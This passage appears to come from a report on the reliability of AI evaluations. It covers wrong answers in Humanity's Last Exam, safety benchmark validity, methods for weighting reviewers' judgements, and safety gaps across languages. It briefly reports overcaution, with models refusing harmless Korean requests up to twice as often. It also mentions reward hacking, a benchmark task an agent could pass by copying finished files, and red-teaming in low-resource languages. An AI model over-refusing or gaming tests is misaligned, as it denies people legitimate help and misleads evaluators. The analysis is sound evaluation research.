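Code checks can't reveal a wrong answer in the dataset. A match with published scores can't either, because a faithful port includes the same wrong answers.

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name by Phan, Gatti and colleagues. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 outside experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains how the organisers chose the questions. A question went to review only if several leading models answered it incorrectly or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field. The organisers also ran a second round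 of review, offered a bounty for reported errors and removed questions that a web search could answer, which left a final public set of 2,500 in April 2025.

The hurdle also favored questions with wrong official answers, because models that answered them correctly were marked wrong. If only 5% of the submissions, or 3,500, had wrong answers and all of these passed the hurdle, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. eBird's experts at least know that the records they receive are doubtful. The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

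FutureHouse, a developer of AI research agents, then audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images, using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, chemists expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

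The exam's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted a question as faulty if even one expert dissented. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how each combined the experts' opinions. The one-dissenter rule can count sound questions as faulty, because the dissenter may be wrong.

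In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on such tests. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and the accompanying explanation, and several AI models attempted it eight times each. Alibaba's experts made the final decision, accepting 668 questions (27%) unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them. This yielded another 1,143 questions. Zhai and colleagues published the remaining 689 as uncertain, with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

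The 73% figure includes questions with ambiguous wording, missing conditions or errors in notation, as well as those with false answers. Zhai and colleagues kept a question in the first group only if they saw no serious risk of ambiguity. After the repairs, eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average across the revised test, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of this gain could be circular, because AI models helped find the faults and suggest corrections, and similar models will tend to give the answers those models proposed. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

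Such errors matter more as models improve. When the exam came out, every model scored below 10%, so errors in the official answers could explain only a small part of the marks they lost. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If 18% of the official answers were wrong and the model never gave one of them, those errors would account for 18 of the about 26 points it lost. An institute that used an exam with this many errors to test for dangerous knowledge would underestimate the danger.

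The exam's makers have kept correcting it. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a version of HLE-Rolling, an edition it continually updates with corrections from the community and outside experts. Another edition, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests, according to its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. An institute that finds an "HLE" score in a company's report therefore needs to ask which edition the company ran.

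*Nature* published the makers' paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), half a year after FutureHouse's audit, but publication did not settle whether the benchmark was accurate. Inspect Evals' preference for published evaluations is a sensible way to screen out weak designs, though peer reviewers rarely have time to check 2,500 answers.

### Whether the score measures the risk

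An evaluation can have clean code and correct answers and still measure something other than the risk in its title. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety evaluations and found that 81% tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Most of these run a fixed list of prompts, so a model can do well on them and still fail in ways the designers didn't anticipate. Only 34% of the 210 evaluations stated which risks they left out.

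The scoring was also crude. In 79% of cases the main or only result was the share of replies that passed or failed, so a rude remark and usable instructions for a weapon would each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels they used.

Yu and colleagues are especially critical of evaluations that treat the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, as a measure of safety. How often people meet harmful replies also depends on how often they make such requests. They suggest a simple adjustment:

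$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}.$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of test requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.9% concerned sexual content. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model failed to refuse gives an estimate of one improper reply about self-harm in roughly 90,000 requests, and one improper reply with sexual content in about 110. The estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 points.

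This example also shows how easily errors get published. Yu and colleagues estimate the frequency of violence and extremism at 1.15% and of sexual content at 0.12%, which makes violence look like the bigger exposure. Their own formula and inputs give 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses the order. The argument still holds with the corrected figures, but an institute that copied the table would have set the wrong priorities.

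The adjusted figure also does not measure harm, because the formula does not account for how serious each bad reply is. One bad reply to a suicidal teenager may matter more than a thousand pieces of unwanted erotica. The calculation also rests on the assumption that real requests are as hard for the model to handle as the test's prompts. A person trying to get around the safeguards will rephrase a request until it works, so the true rate for deliberate misuse could be much higher.

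A reviewer of the poisoning evaluation with the same concerns would ask how a model could score highly without giving safe advice. If the scorer looks only for a helpline number, a model that opens every medical reply with one would get full marks even if it then recommended salt water to induce vomiting. The reviewer would also ask which parents the items leave out, such as those who send a photograph or can't name the product. These questions require knowledge of poisonings, parents and language models, and few reviewers have all three. Inspect Evals formerly asked for this kind of judgement in a validity report, but it is now voluntary under the register.

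### How much AI reviewers can take over

Human reviewers are scarce, so maintainers use AI for much of the checking. A language model does the first review of every code change proposed to Inspect Evals, but contributors must review and test any AI-written code themselves before submitting it. The maintainers say that agents currently do best when paired with a human.

Inspect Evals also provides scanners, each of which has a model search the logs for one kind of problem: a failure caused by a network fault or missing software, a correct answer in the wrong format, a refusal on ethical grounds, or a success through reward hacking. Contributors can add other scanners, such as one for truncated replies, and decide whether a flag should invalidate a success or a failure. According to the guide, scanning is faster than reading the logs by hand but may miss subtler faults.

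The evidence on checking items is encouraging, at least where an answer is clearly right or wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A month later, after a human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported corrections to errors in 42% of the problems. The two figures may not count the same kinds of error, so readers can't infer from them how many flags were false alarms. Still, AI had helped find serious faults in much of a test that experts had already checked, so it is hard to argue that expert review alone is enough.

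AI reviewers can also find faults in practical tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line, and each task had received an average of three hours of human review. When an outside auditor had Claude Opus 4.5 compare each task's instructions with the tests that decide whether an agent has succeeded, the model flagged 15 tasks. The auditor confirmed ten of the flags, rejected two, and lacked the expertise to judge three. In one confirmed case, an agent was supposed to recover lost changes from a project's history, but it could have passed by copying the finished files from another folder.

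A false alarm takes up some of an expert's time. A missed fault is worse, and neither audit measured how many the AI missed. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in a question or its official answer, so confident disagreement with that answer is a useful signal. This signal fails when the models make the same mistake as the question-writer. If a popular website gives outdated advice about vomiting and the nurse's colleague relied on it, a model trained on that website may well approve the answer.

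There is less reason to trust AI with judgements of validity. The nearest evidence concerns research proposals, not tests. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Wang (November 2026) reran the study with newer models, which did no better. Two scored near chance and one below it.

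A finished evaluation gives a reviewer, human or AI, more to go on than a proposal does, because it comes with code, items and logs to inspect. But the reviewer still has to decide whether the thing being measured matters, which is close to what the TASTE study asked its experts to decide. Until someone tests AI reviewers on evaluations with known validity flaws, an institute would do better to have them check code, logs and answers, and keep its few human specialists for judging what a score means.

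## Judging and weighting contributors' expertise

Suppose three people offer to check the labels in the nurse's poisoning evaluation: a toxicologist, a paramedic and a pharmacy student. They disagree on a dozen of the 200 items, so the maintainers have to decide whose answers go into the dataset. They could defer to the toxicologist's qualifications, test all three reviewers on items with known answers, or take a vote. An institute has much the same options when it chooses among evaluations by people it has never met.

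### What credentials can predict

The Inspect Evals contribution guide gives priority to evaluations that are "credibly sourced", and its examples of credible sources include AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, academic groups, and evaluation organisations such as METR and Scale AI. Work from less prominent sources has lower priority. Maintainers generally turn down an individual's unpublished design, but they can accept one if there is strong evidence that it is credible and useful. This policy screens for competence better than for independence, since some of the listed sources are companies whose own models an institute would be testing.

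The guide's preference for credible sources carries less weight now that the guide is only advisory for the register. None of the checks that Inspect Evals lists for the register covers the author's standing, so an institute can't assume that a listed evaluation comes from a source the maintainers consider credible.

If a test has a prominent author, many people have probably heard of it, but an institute can infer little about the quality of its code. Chu and colleagues measured prominence by the highest h-index among a test's authors, which reflects how many well-cited papers a researcher has written. They found a strong rank correlation of 0.71 between this h-index and the test's citations per day, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. They found no significant correlation between the h-index and any of their measures of code quality.

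This evidence against credentials is weaker than it may seem. Chu and colleagues scored only 27 repositories, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Their quality scores also measure how tidy and maintainable the code is, and tidy code can contain wrong answers. One credential was associated with better code, as universities higher in a world ranking tended to produce more maintainable repositories, with a correlation of 0.57.

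Research on experts in other fields also supports giving reputation at most a modest role. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports a study in which 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10, then answered factual questions from their own field. The specialists largely agreed on who the best experts were, even in workshops where most of them knew each other only from one-minute introductions. Their ratings rose with years of experience but did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any of the six workshops.

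Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a real relationship between reputation and accuracy could have gone undetected. The average correlation across all six, weighted by their size, is about 0.18 in favour of the better-regarded experts. If that is right, reputation accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy among people an organiser has already chosen as relevant experts. Reputation may be more useful for distinguishing experts from laypeople.

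Specific training seems to be a better guide to expertise than seniority. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a relevant formal qualification correctly judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound 85% of the time. Qualification made a significant difference, but work experience did not. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports no relationship between people's education, publications or experience and their skill at predicting which research findings would hold up, but those who knew more statistics did better. However, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that, among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, those who had published something were somewhat better at judging how sure to be, though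 there were no clear differences by title, employer or age. For the poisoning evaluation, the toxicologist's training in poisons is probably a better reason to listen to her than a professorship.

Maintainers can reasonably reply that they can't check everything. Abbas and colleagues say that judging the quality and credibility of evaluations is "resource intensive" and often requires knowledge of the subject. Suppose a maintainer has time for ten thorough reviews, and 60% of evaluations from established groups are sound but only 30% of those from unknown individuals. If she reviews only the established groups' work, she can expect to find six sound evaluations, compared with three if she reviews only the unknown individuals' work. Looking up an author takes a minute, so reputation can be worth using as a first screen even if it isn't a very good guide.

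If the screen keeps a maintainer from ever reviewing unknown contributors, she will never discover whether the 30% figure was right. She could reserve one or two of her ten reviews for unknown contributors picked at random. Once she has reviewed an evaluation thoroughly, she should mostly disregard its author's reputation, because the review is much better evidence.

### Measuring performance

eBird's researchers can estimate a birdwatcher's skill from her ordinary checklists, without setting her a test. They explain the method in *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?* (Kelling, Johnston and colleagues, 2015). A skilled observer adds new species to her list faster than a beginner does, but a long list could also come from a rich marsh, a spring morning or a five-hour walk. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to complete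 checklists from six regions of the United States. In simplified form,

$$\log E[N] = \text{place} + \text{season} + \text{time of day} + \text{effort} + u_i + v_i h + \lambda \log m,$$

where $N$ is the number of species on a checklist, $h$ is the number of hours spent watching and $m$ is how many checklists the observer has submitted so far. The terms $u_i$ and $v_i$ belong to observer $i$ alone. They capture how many species she tends to report and how much each extra hour adds, compared with other people in the same conditions.

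The model then calculates a skill index for each observer, which is the number of species it predicts they would list on a standard imaginary outing. The outing is a one-kilometre walk through habitat typical of the region, lasting one hour from 7 a.m. on 1 September. Observers with high and low indices reported easy birds, such as blue jays and wild turkeys, at similar rates, but those with high indices reported far more of the birds that people identify by ear or struggle to tell apart, such as flycatchers and gulls. Everyone whom Kelling and colleagues knew to be an expert, including some who had written identification articles, scored in the top quarter. Adding the index to 120 models of where species occur improved 93% of them by one measure of accuracy and 88% by another.

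The index mainly measures how many species an observer misses. A birdwatcher who records every bird she thinks she heard will also have long lists and a high index, as long as her guesses are plausible enough to pass eBird's filter. The improved models do not rule this out, because Kelling and colleagues tested them against reports from other checklists, some of which may also have been wrong.

The method also depends on many people doing the same task. Even the smallest of the six regions had 945 observers, who could all see roughly the same birds. A volunteer who contributes AI evaluations may port only one or two, and a second port of the same test adds little to a library.

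An organiser can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same questions. The World Health Organization (WHO) did so in 2013 and 2014, when it needed to know how much disease came from food, water and other sources in regions with hardly any data. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that 72 experts first answered 10 to 15 questions whose answers the organisers could check. One asked what rate of campylobacter infections a European agency would report for 2012. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* calls these seed questions and explains that, ideally, nobody knows the answers when the experts reply but everyone learns them later.

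The experts gave a range for each answer as well as a best estimate. An expert earned a high weight if her ranges contained the true values about as often as they should and were narrow enough to be useful. The organisers then used these weights to combine the experts' responses to the questions whose answers nobody could check.

Only four of the 72 experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy, and most were overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated. Giving every expert equal weight produced acceptable accuracy but very wide ranges. Weighting by performance made the combined answers about twice as informative, by Aspinall and colleagues' measure, and gave the better overall score in 69% of the 112 WHO panels. It did so in 97% of 33 earlier panels from other studies. Both percentages probably overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers scored the weighted answers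 on the same questions they had used to set the weights. The WHO panels also shared many members, so their results are far from independent.

### Taking a vote

Snapshot Serengeti uses no measure of individual skill. Online volunteers, who need no training or entry test, identify the animals in pictures from automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 28,000 people classified 1.51 million images, with an average of 27 people looking at each.

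The project settles each image by plurality: the species with the most votes wins, even if most people voted for something else. Suppose seven volunteers say wildebeest, five say buffalo and three say topi, a kind of antelope. The answer is wildebeest, but a researcher would want to know how shaky it is. Swanson and colleagues calculated three measures of certainty. One is the share of votes for the winner, here 47%. Another is the share of volunteers who saw no animal at all, which best predicted whether even experts would find the image impossible to identify. The most useful for spotting wrong answers was evenness,

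$$-\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of votes for species $i$ and $S$ is the number of different species that people named. Evenness is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes split equally. For the wildebeest it is 0.95.

The vote matched the experts' verdict on 97.9% of 3,829 randomly chosen images. Individual experts matched the experts' consensus 96.6% of the time, and individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. The vote was right 99.8% of the time when evenness was below 0.5, but only 71% of the time when it was above 0.75, so a project can use evenness to pick out the doubtful images for its experts.

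Accuracy was much lower for some animals than the overall figure suggests. It was 100% for giraffes but only 50% for aardwolves, which are small striped relatives of the hyena. Swanson and colleagues found that errors generally increased with a species' rarity. Extra votes hardly helped with some rare animals, such as civets and striped hyenas, for which accuracy was still low after 30 people had voted. This would be expected if most people make the same mistake. If each volunteer has a 40% chance of recognising an aardwolf and otherwise says jackal, a majority vote of five volunteers will be right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 15% of the time.

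Labels for an AI evaluation could fail in the same way. If a panel correctly labels 99% of 190 ordinary poisoning items but only half of ten unusual ones, its overall accuracy is still almost 97%, even though the unusual items may be the ones where a parent most needs good advice.

Reviewers should be free to abstain when an evaluation has only two or three of them, because one guess could settle the answer. In some languages, it may be hard to find even that many. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a study of research findings, the more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim lay outside their expertise. Snapshot Serengeti has no "I don't know" button, because students in an early trial used it too much, but with 27 people per image, a few guesses do little harm.

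### Weighting votes by skill

A simple vote can also waste the best reviewer's knowledge. Suppose the toxicologist is right about 90% of the labels, the paramedic and the student are each right about 60%, and they make their mistakes independently. Each label is either right or wrong. The majority is correct if all three reviewers are correct or exactly two are, which happens with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 + 2(0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4) + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.792.$$

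The panel is right 79.2% of the time, so the maintainers would do better to ask the toxicologist alone. To fix this, they can give a reviewer who is right with probability $p$ a weight equal to her log-odds,

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The toxicologist's vote gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each. Their combined weight is only about 0.81, so they can't outvote her, and the panel's accuracy returns to 90%. Their votes still help show how likely the answer is to be correct. If right and wrong labels were equally likely to begin with, the toxicologist's verdict is 95% likely to be correct when both colleagues agree with her and 80% likely when both disagree. Overruling her would take six reviewers as accurate as her colleagues, all voting against her.

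Maintainers rarely know these percentages in advance. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates the true labels and each reviewer's error rates together, from the votes alone. It describes each reviewer with a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each verdict for each true label. For an item with true label $T$ and votes $v_1, v_2, \ldots$,

$$P(T = k \mid v) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, v_j),$$

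where $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is overall and $\theta_j(k, v_j)$ is the probability that reviewer $j$ gives verdict $v_j$ when the true label is $k$. A computer starts with the share of votes for each label as a first guess at the truth. It measures every reviewer against that guess, gives more weight to those who did well, makes a better guess, and repeats the process until the numbers settle. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to panels of AI judges, states its main assumption: once the true label is fixed, the reviewers' verdicts are independent of one another.

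The model can find the best reviewer without an answer key because good reviewers agree with others more often. In the example, the toxicologist agrees with each colleague 58% of the time, but the colleagues agree with each other only 52% of the time. If each reviewer is equally likely to be wrong whatever the true label, and better than chance, the toxicologist's accuracy $p_1$ follows from these three rates:

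$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2 \times 0.58 - 1)^2}{2 \times 0.52 - 1} = 0.64, \qquad p_1 = 0.9.$$

With so few reviewers, a handful of votes can change the estimate substantially. An agreement rate of 52% on 200 items means that the paramedic and the student agree on 104. If they agreed on two fewer, the formula would put the toxicologist's accuracy at an impossible 107%, and if they agreed on four more, at 78%. The full model would keep the figure below 100%, but it would have no more information than the same votes provide, so a panel this small needs items with known answers.

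With more data, the confusion matrix can also capture differences between a reviewer's error rates on safe and unsafe replies. Suppose a cautious reviewer flags 98% of unsafe replies but also 30% of safe ones. A reply she passes is very likely to be safe, because she passes safe replies 35 times as often as unsafe ones. Her "unsafe" verdicts are much weaker evidence, since she flags unsafe replies only about three times as often as safe ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the Dawid-Skene model with a simpler one called GLAD, which gives each reviewer a single ability score and each item a difficulty score. GLAD can account for items that are hard for everyone, but not for the difference between this reviewer's two error rates.

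### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All of these calculations go wrong if reviewers share their errors. Suppose six people join the toxicologist, each right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they outvote her only when all six disagree with her, and the panel is right slightly more than 90% of the time. If the six instead look up every answer on the same outdated website, they always agree, their combined weight of 2.43 always exceeds her 2.20, and the panel is right only 60% of the time.

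The Dawid-Skene model would make matters worse. Because the six never disagree with one another, it would estimate their accuracy at close to 100% and the toxicologist's at 58%, which is how often she agrees with them. People could exploit this weakness by coordinating false votes.

AI judges have shown the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to decide how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from the other. He compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

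$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset it was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

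Kohli then tried the Dawid-Skene model and weights based on accuracy, which closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. But the best judge was not the same model on all three datasets, and Kohli could identify it only by comparing the judges with the human labels. People also often disagree on these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the strongest models. Newer judges are probably more accurate, but they could still share mistakes.

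*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) suggests that an institute with a limited number of items with known answers should use them to learn how each AI judge errs, and keep the whole panel. This usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate judges. Kohli's results suggest that it will help much less when the judges tend to be wrong on the same items. In the poisoning example, the maintainers would gain more from one paramedic who doesn't use the website than from ten more people who do.

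### Weighting people, items and whole tests

So far the weights have applied to people, to help find the right label. An institute may also want some items to count more than others in a model's score, which requires a different kind of judgement. Suppose 20 of the 200 items in the poisoning evaluation concern swallowed button batteries and other emergencies where bad advice could kill, while the rest are less serious. Model A gives safe advice on 90% of the less serious items and 40% of the emergencies. Model B does so on 80% and 90%, respectively. With equal weights, A scores 85% and B 81%. If each emergency counts ten times as much as a less serious item, A scores 64% and B 85%.

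No analysis of reviewers' votes could have produced the factor of ten, because it expresses how much worse one failure is than another. Nor can an institute use difficulty in its place, since an item may be hard to label and still matter little. Unequal weights also make a score less precise. With weights $w_i$, the evaluation is about as precise as one with

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

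equally weighted items, if all the items vary to the same extent. Here that comes to 66 instead of 200. Reporting the emergencies separately would avoid having to choose a factor, though a score from only 20 items would still be imprecise.

Weighting whole tests raises other problems. If an institute pools the items from several tests, an exam with 2,500 questions counts for more than 60 times as much as Cybench with its 40 hacking challenges. If it averages the tests' scores instead, nine reassuring results can hide one alarming one. Two tests that share items or code also provide less evidence than two built independently. The reputation of a test's author has no obvious place in this calculation, since even a well-designed test of school arithmetic by a famous researcher shouldn't get much weight in a judgement about hacking.

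### Judging test design

Labels and code usually have right answers, so voting and performance measures can carry over to them. To find good code reviewers, maintainers could plant faults, such as a scorer that rejects paraphrases, in copies of sound evaluations and mix in some unaltered copies. Faults they have already fixed in their own library would be realistic examples. They would need to count false alarms as well as faults found, since otherwise reviewers would do best by flagging everything.

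Ten seeded control items of this kind are enough to show that a reviewer isn't reading the code, but too few to reliably distinguish a very good reviewer from a fairly good one. If a reviewer finds nine out of ten planted faults, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98%. Treated as an accuracy, that range would give her a log-odds weight from about 0.4 to 4, so setting precise weights would require many more items.

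Many design questions have no known right answer, such as whether a reply counts as safe if it mentions the poison helpline only in its fifth sentence. The toxicologist and the paramedic might disagree because they have seen different kinds of emergency, without either being wrong. The Dawid-Skene model assumes one true label, so it would treat whoever is usually in the minority as error-prone. On a panel of six hospital doctors and one nurse who answers helpline calls, the nurse could lose influence because she alone knows how frightened parents read instructions.

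For such questions, a vote is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, people gave private estimates, saw everyone else's, usually discussed the differences, and then answered again in private. Average accuracy improved substantially in all six groups, and a group's average answer was generally about as good as that of its most highly regarded member, or better. These were factual questions, so the result only indirectly supports using the method for design questions. But such a discussion would at least give the helpline nurse a chance to explain her vote before anyone discounts it.

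Some aspects of design do lead to predictions an institute can check, and these could serve as seed questions. Before running the poisoning evaluation, the institute might ask its designers how far scores will fall if the questions contain spelling mistakes, or which items an outside panel will dispute. Good predictions would suggest that a designer understands how models and items behave, but wouldn't show that she knows which dangers matter most. The WHO accepted a similar gap when it used questions about food supplies and child mortality to help weight experts' judgements on how diseases spread.

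A contributor's track record could provide evidence that a short test can't, such as how many faults users found in her earlier evaluations, how quickly she corrected them, and whether other laboratories could reproduce her scores. A simple count of faults would be unfair to contributors of popular evaluations, because more people check their work, and an evaluation with no reported faults may just be one that nobody has examined. Maintainers would therefore have to adjust for the amount of checking, much as eBird adjusts for hours in the field. Newcomers have no record, so maintainers would have to judge them on control items or review their work directly.

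## What speakers of underrepresented languages add to safety testing

Speakers of an underrepresented language can often see problems in a test that the rest of the panel can't. A language is underrepresented if it has little presence in AI training data, safety tests and pools of reviewers, however many people speak it. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, but *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names only one openly downloadable language model whose developers explicitly document support for it.

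### How far safety differs by language

In *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Masakhane, a network for work on African languages, and at several universities measured the gap between ten AI models' replies in English and in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They gave the models safe and unsafe requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how they handled the risk and for the quality of the language. Four of the ten models illustrate the range of scores.

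| Model | Handling of risk, African languages | Handling of risk, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 2 points lower on handling risk in the African languages than in English, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 44 points lower. The English requests describe the same African situations, so unfamiliar settings can't explain the difference. Luna's scores may be slightly inflated because a closely related model judged its responses.

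The scores for language quality matter because a model that can't write Hausa may look safe. Azime and colleagues found many replies that didn't help with an unsafe request only because they were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, reports that apparent safety often came from a failure to understand the request. An institute that counted such replies as refusals would overestimate the model's safety, and it could miss a growing danger as later models learned the language.

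Some published safety gaps between languages rest on very few replies. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%). The rate reached 24% on one set of Yoruba prompts, but that was six of 25 replies, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 45%. One program translated the prompts, another labelled the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels.

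Models can also be more cautious in another language than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study for the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, compared English and Korean using 1,235 harmful tasks and 14 models. On tasks with no local references, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful replies in Korean, and the average difference across all 14 was about 10 points on a 100-point scale. But testers had refined the prompts in English against mostly American models, so translation may have made them less effective. When Lee and colleagues made the same requests in plain sentences, the five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while the five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6 points. Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, up to about twice as often, so some of the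 extra caution was indiscriminate.

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and report that safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this figure counts the prompts on which all 12 versions got the same verdict, it could be this low even if each version matched the usual verdict 84.3% of the time. If those matches were independent, all 12 versions would match on only about 13% of prompts, because $0.843^{12} \approx 0.129$.

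An institute therefore can't infer a model's safety in Hausa from its English score, and a developer's statement that it tested the model in Hausa may not help much either. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French and found that claims of broad coverage routinely didn't hold for individual languages. Developers now offer safety filters for as many as 119 languages, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data behind such filters rely heavily on machine translations from English.

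### Translated, adapted and locally written tests

Suppose the nurse wants a Yoruba version of her poisoning evaluation for families in Nigeria. She starts with the dishwasher tablet item, whose label is "No, and call the helpline."

A translator keeps the dishwasher tablet, the question and the poison helpline, and changes only the language, so the nurse can compare a model's English and Yoruba replies item by item. But if few of the families own a dishwasher, the item tests a situation that hardly ever arises. If they have no poison helpline to call, the label marks useless advice as correct.

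Someone who adapts the item keeps the question but changes the details. In the adapted version, the child has drunk kerosene from a soft-drink bottle, and the label becomes "No, and take him to the nearest hospital."

A speaker who writes a test item from scratch might remember a grandmother who wanted to give a poisoned child palm oil, a traditional remedy, and ask whether that is safe after the child swallows kerosene. A translator would not have written this item, because the English source item mentions no remedy. But with no English version to compare, the model could answer wrongly because of the language, the remedy or both, and testers couldn't tell which. Translating the new item into English and testing the model on both versions can separate these causes.

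Lee and colleagues separated language from setting in a similar way. They took 670 tasks that mention particular places, people or institutions and prepared four versions of each, in English or Korean and with an American or a Korean setting. Native speakers replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one, then translated the result back into English as a check. If $R$ is a model's harm score, the effect of the setting is

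$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(R_{\text{En,US}} - R_{\text{En,KR}}) + (R_{\text{Ko,US}} - R_{\text{Ko,KR}})\right],$$

which is the average drop from an American to a Korean setting when the language stays the same. It came to about 4 points, compared with 10 for language.

This might suggest that a translated test captures most of what matters. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers some support, reporting that models internally represent translated and locally adapted prompts in much the same way, but English ones very differently. But Lee and colleagues kept the harmful purpose of every task fixed, so their test can't reveal harms that have no American equivalent. They also discuss another Korean test, KSAFE-MM, whose makers wrote new questions about sensitive Korean subjects and found models less safe on them, though that test also used images.

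### The institutes' joint test

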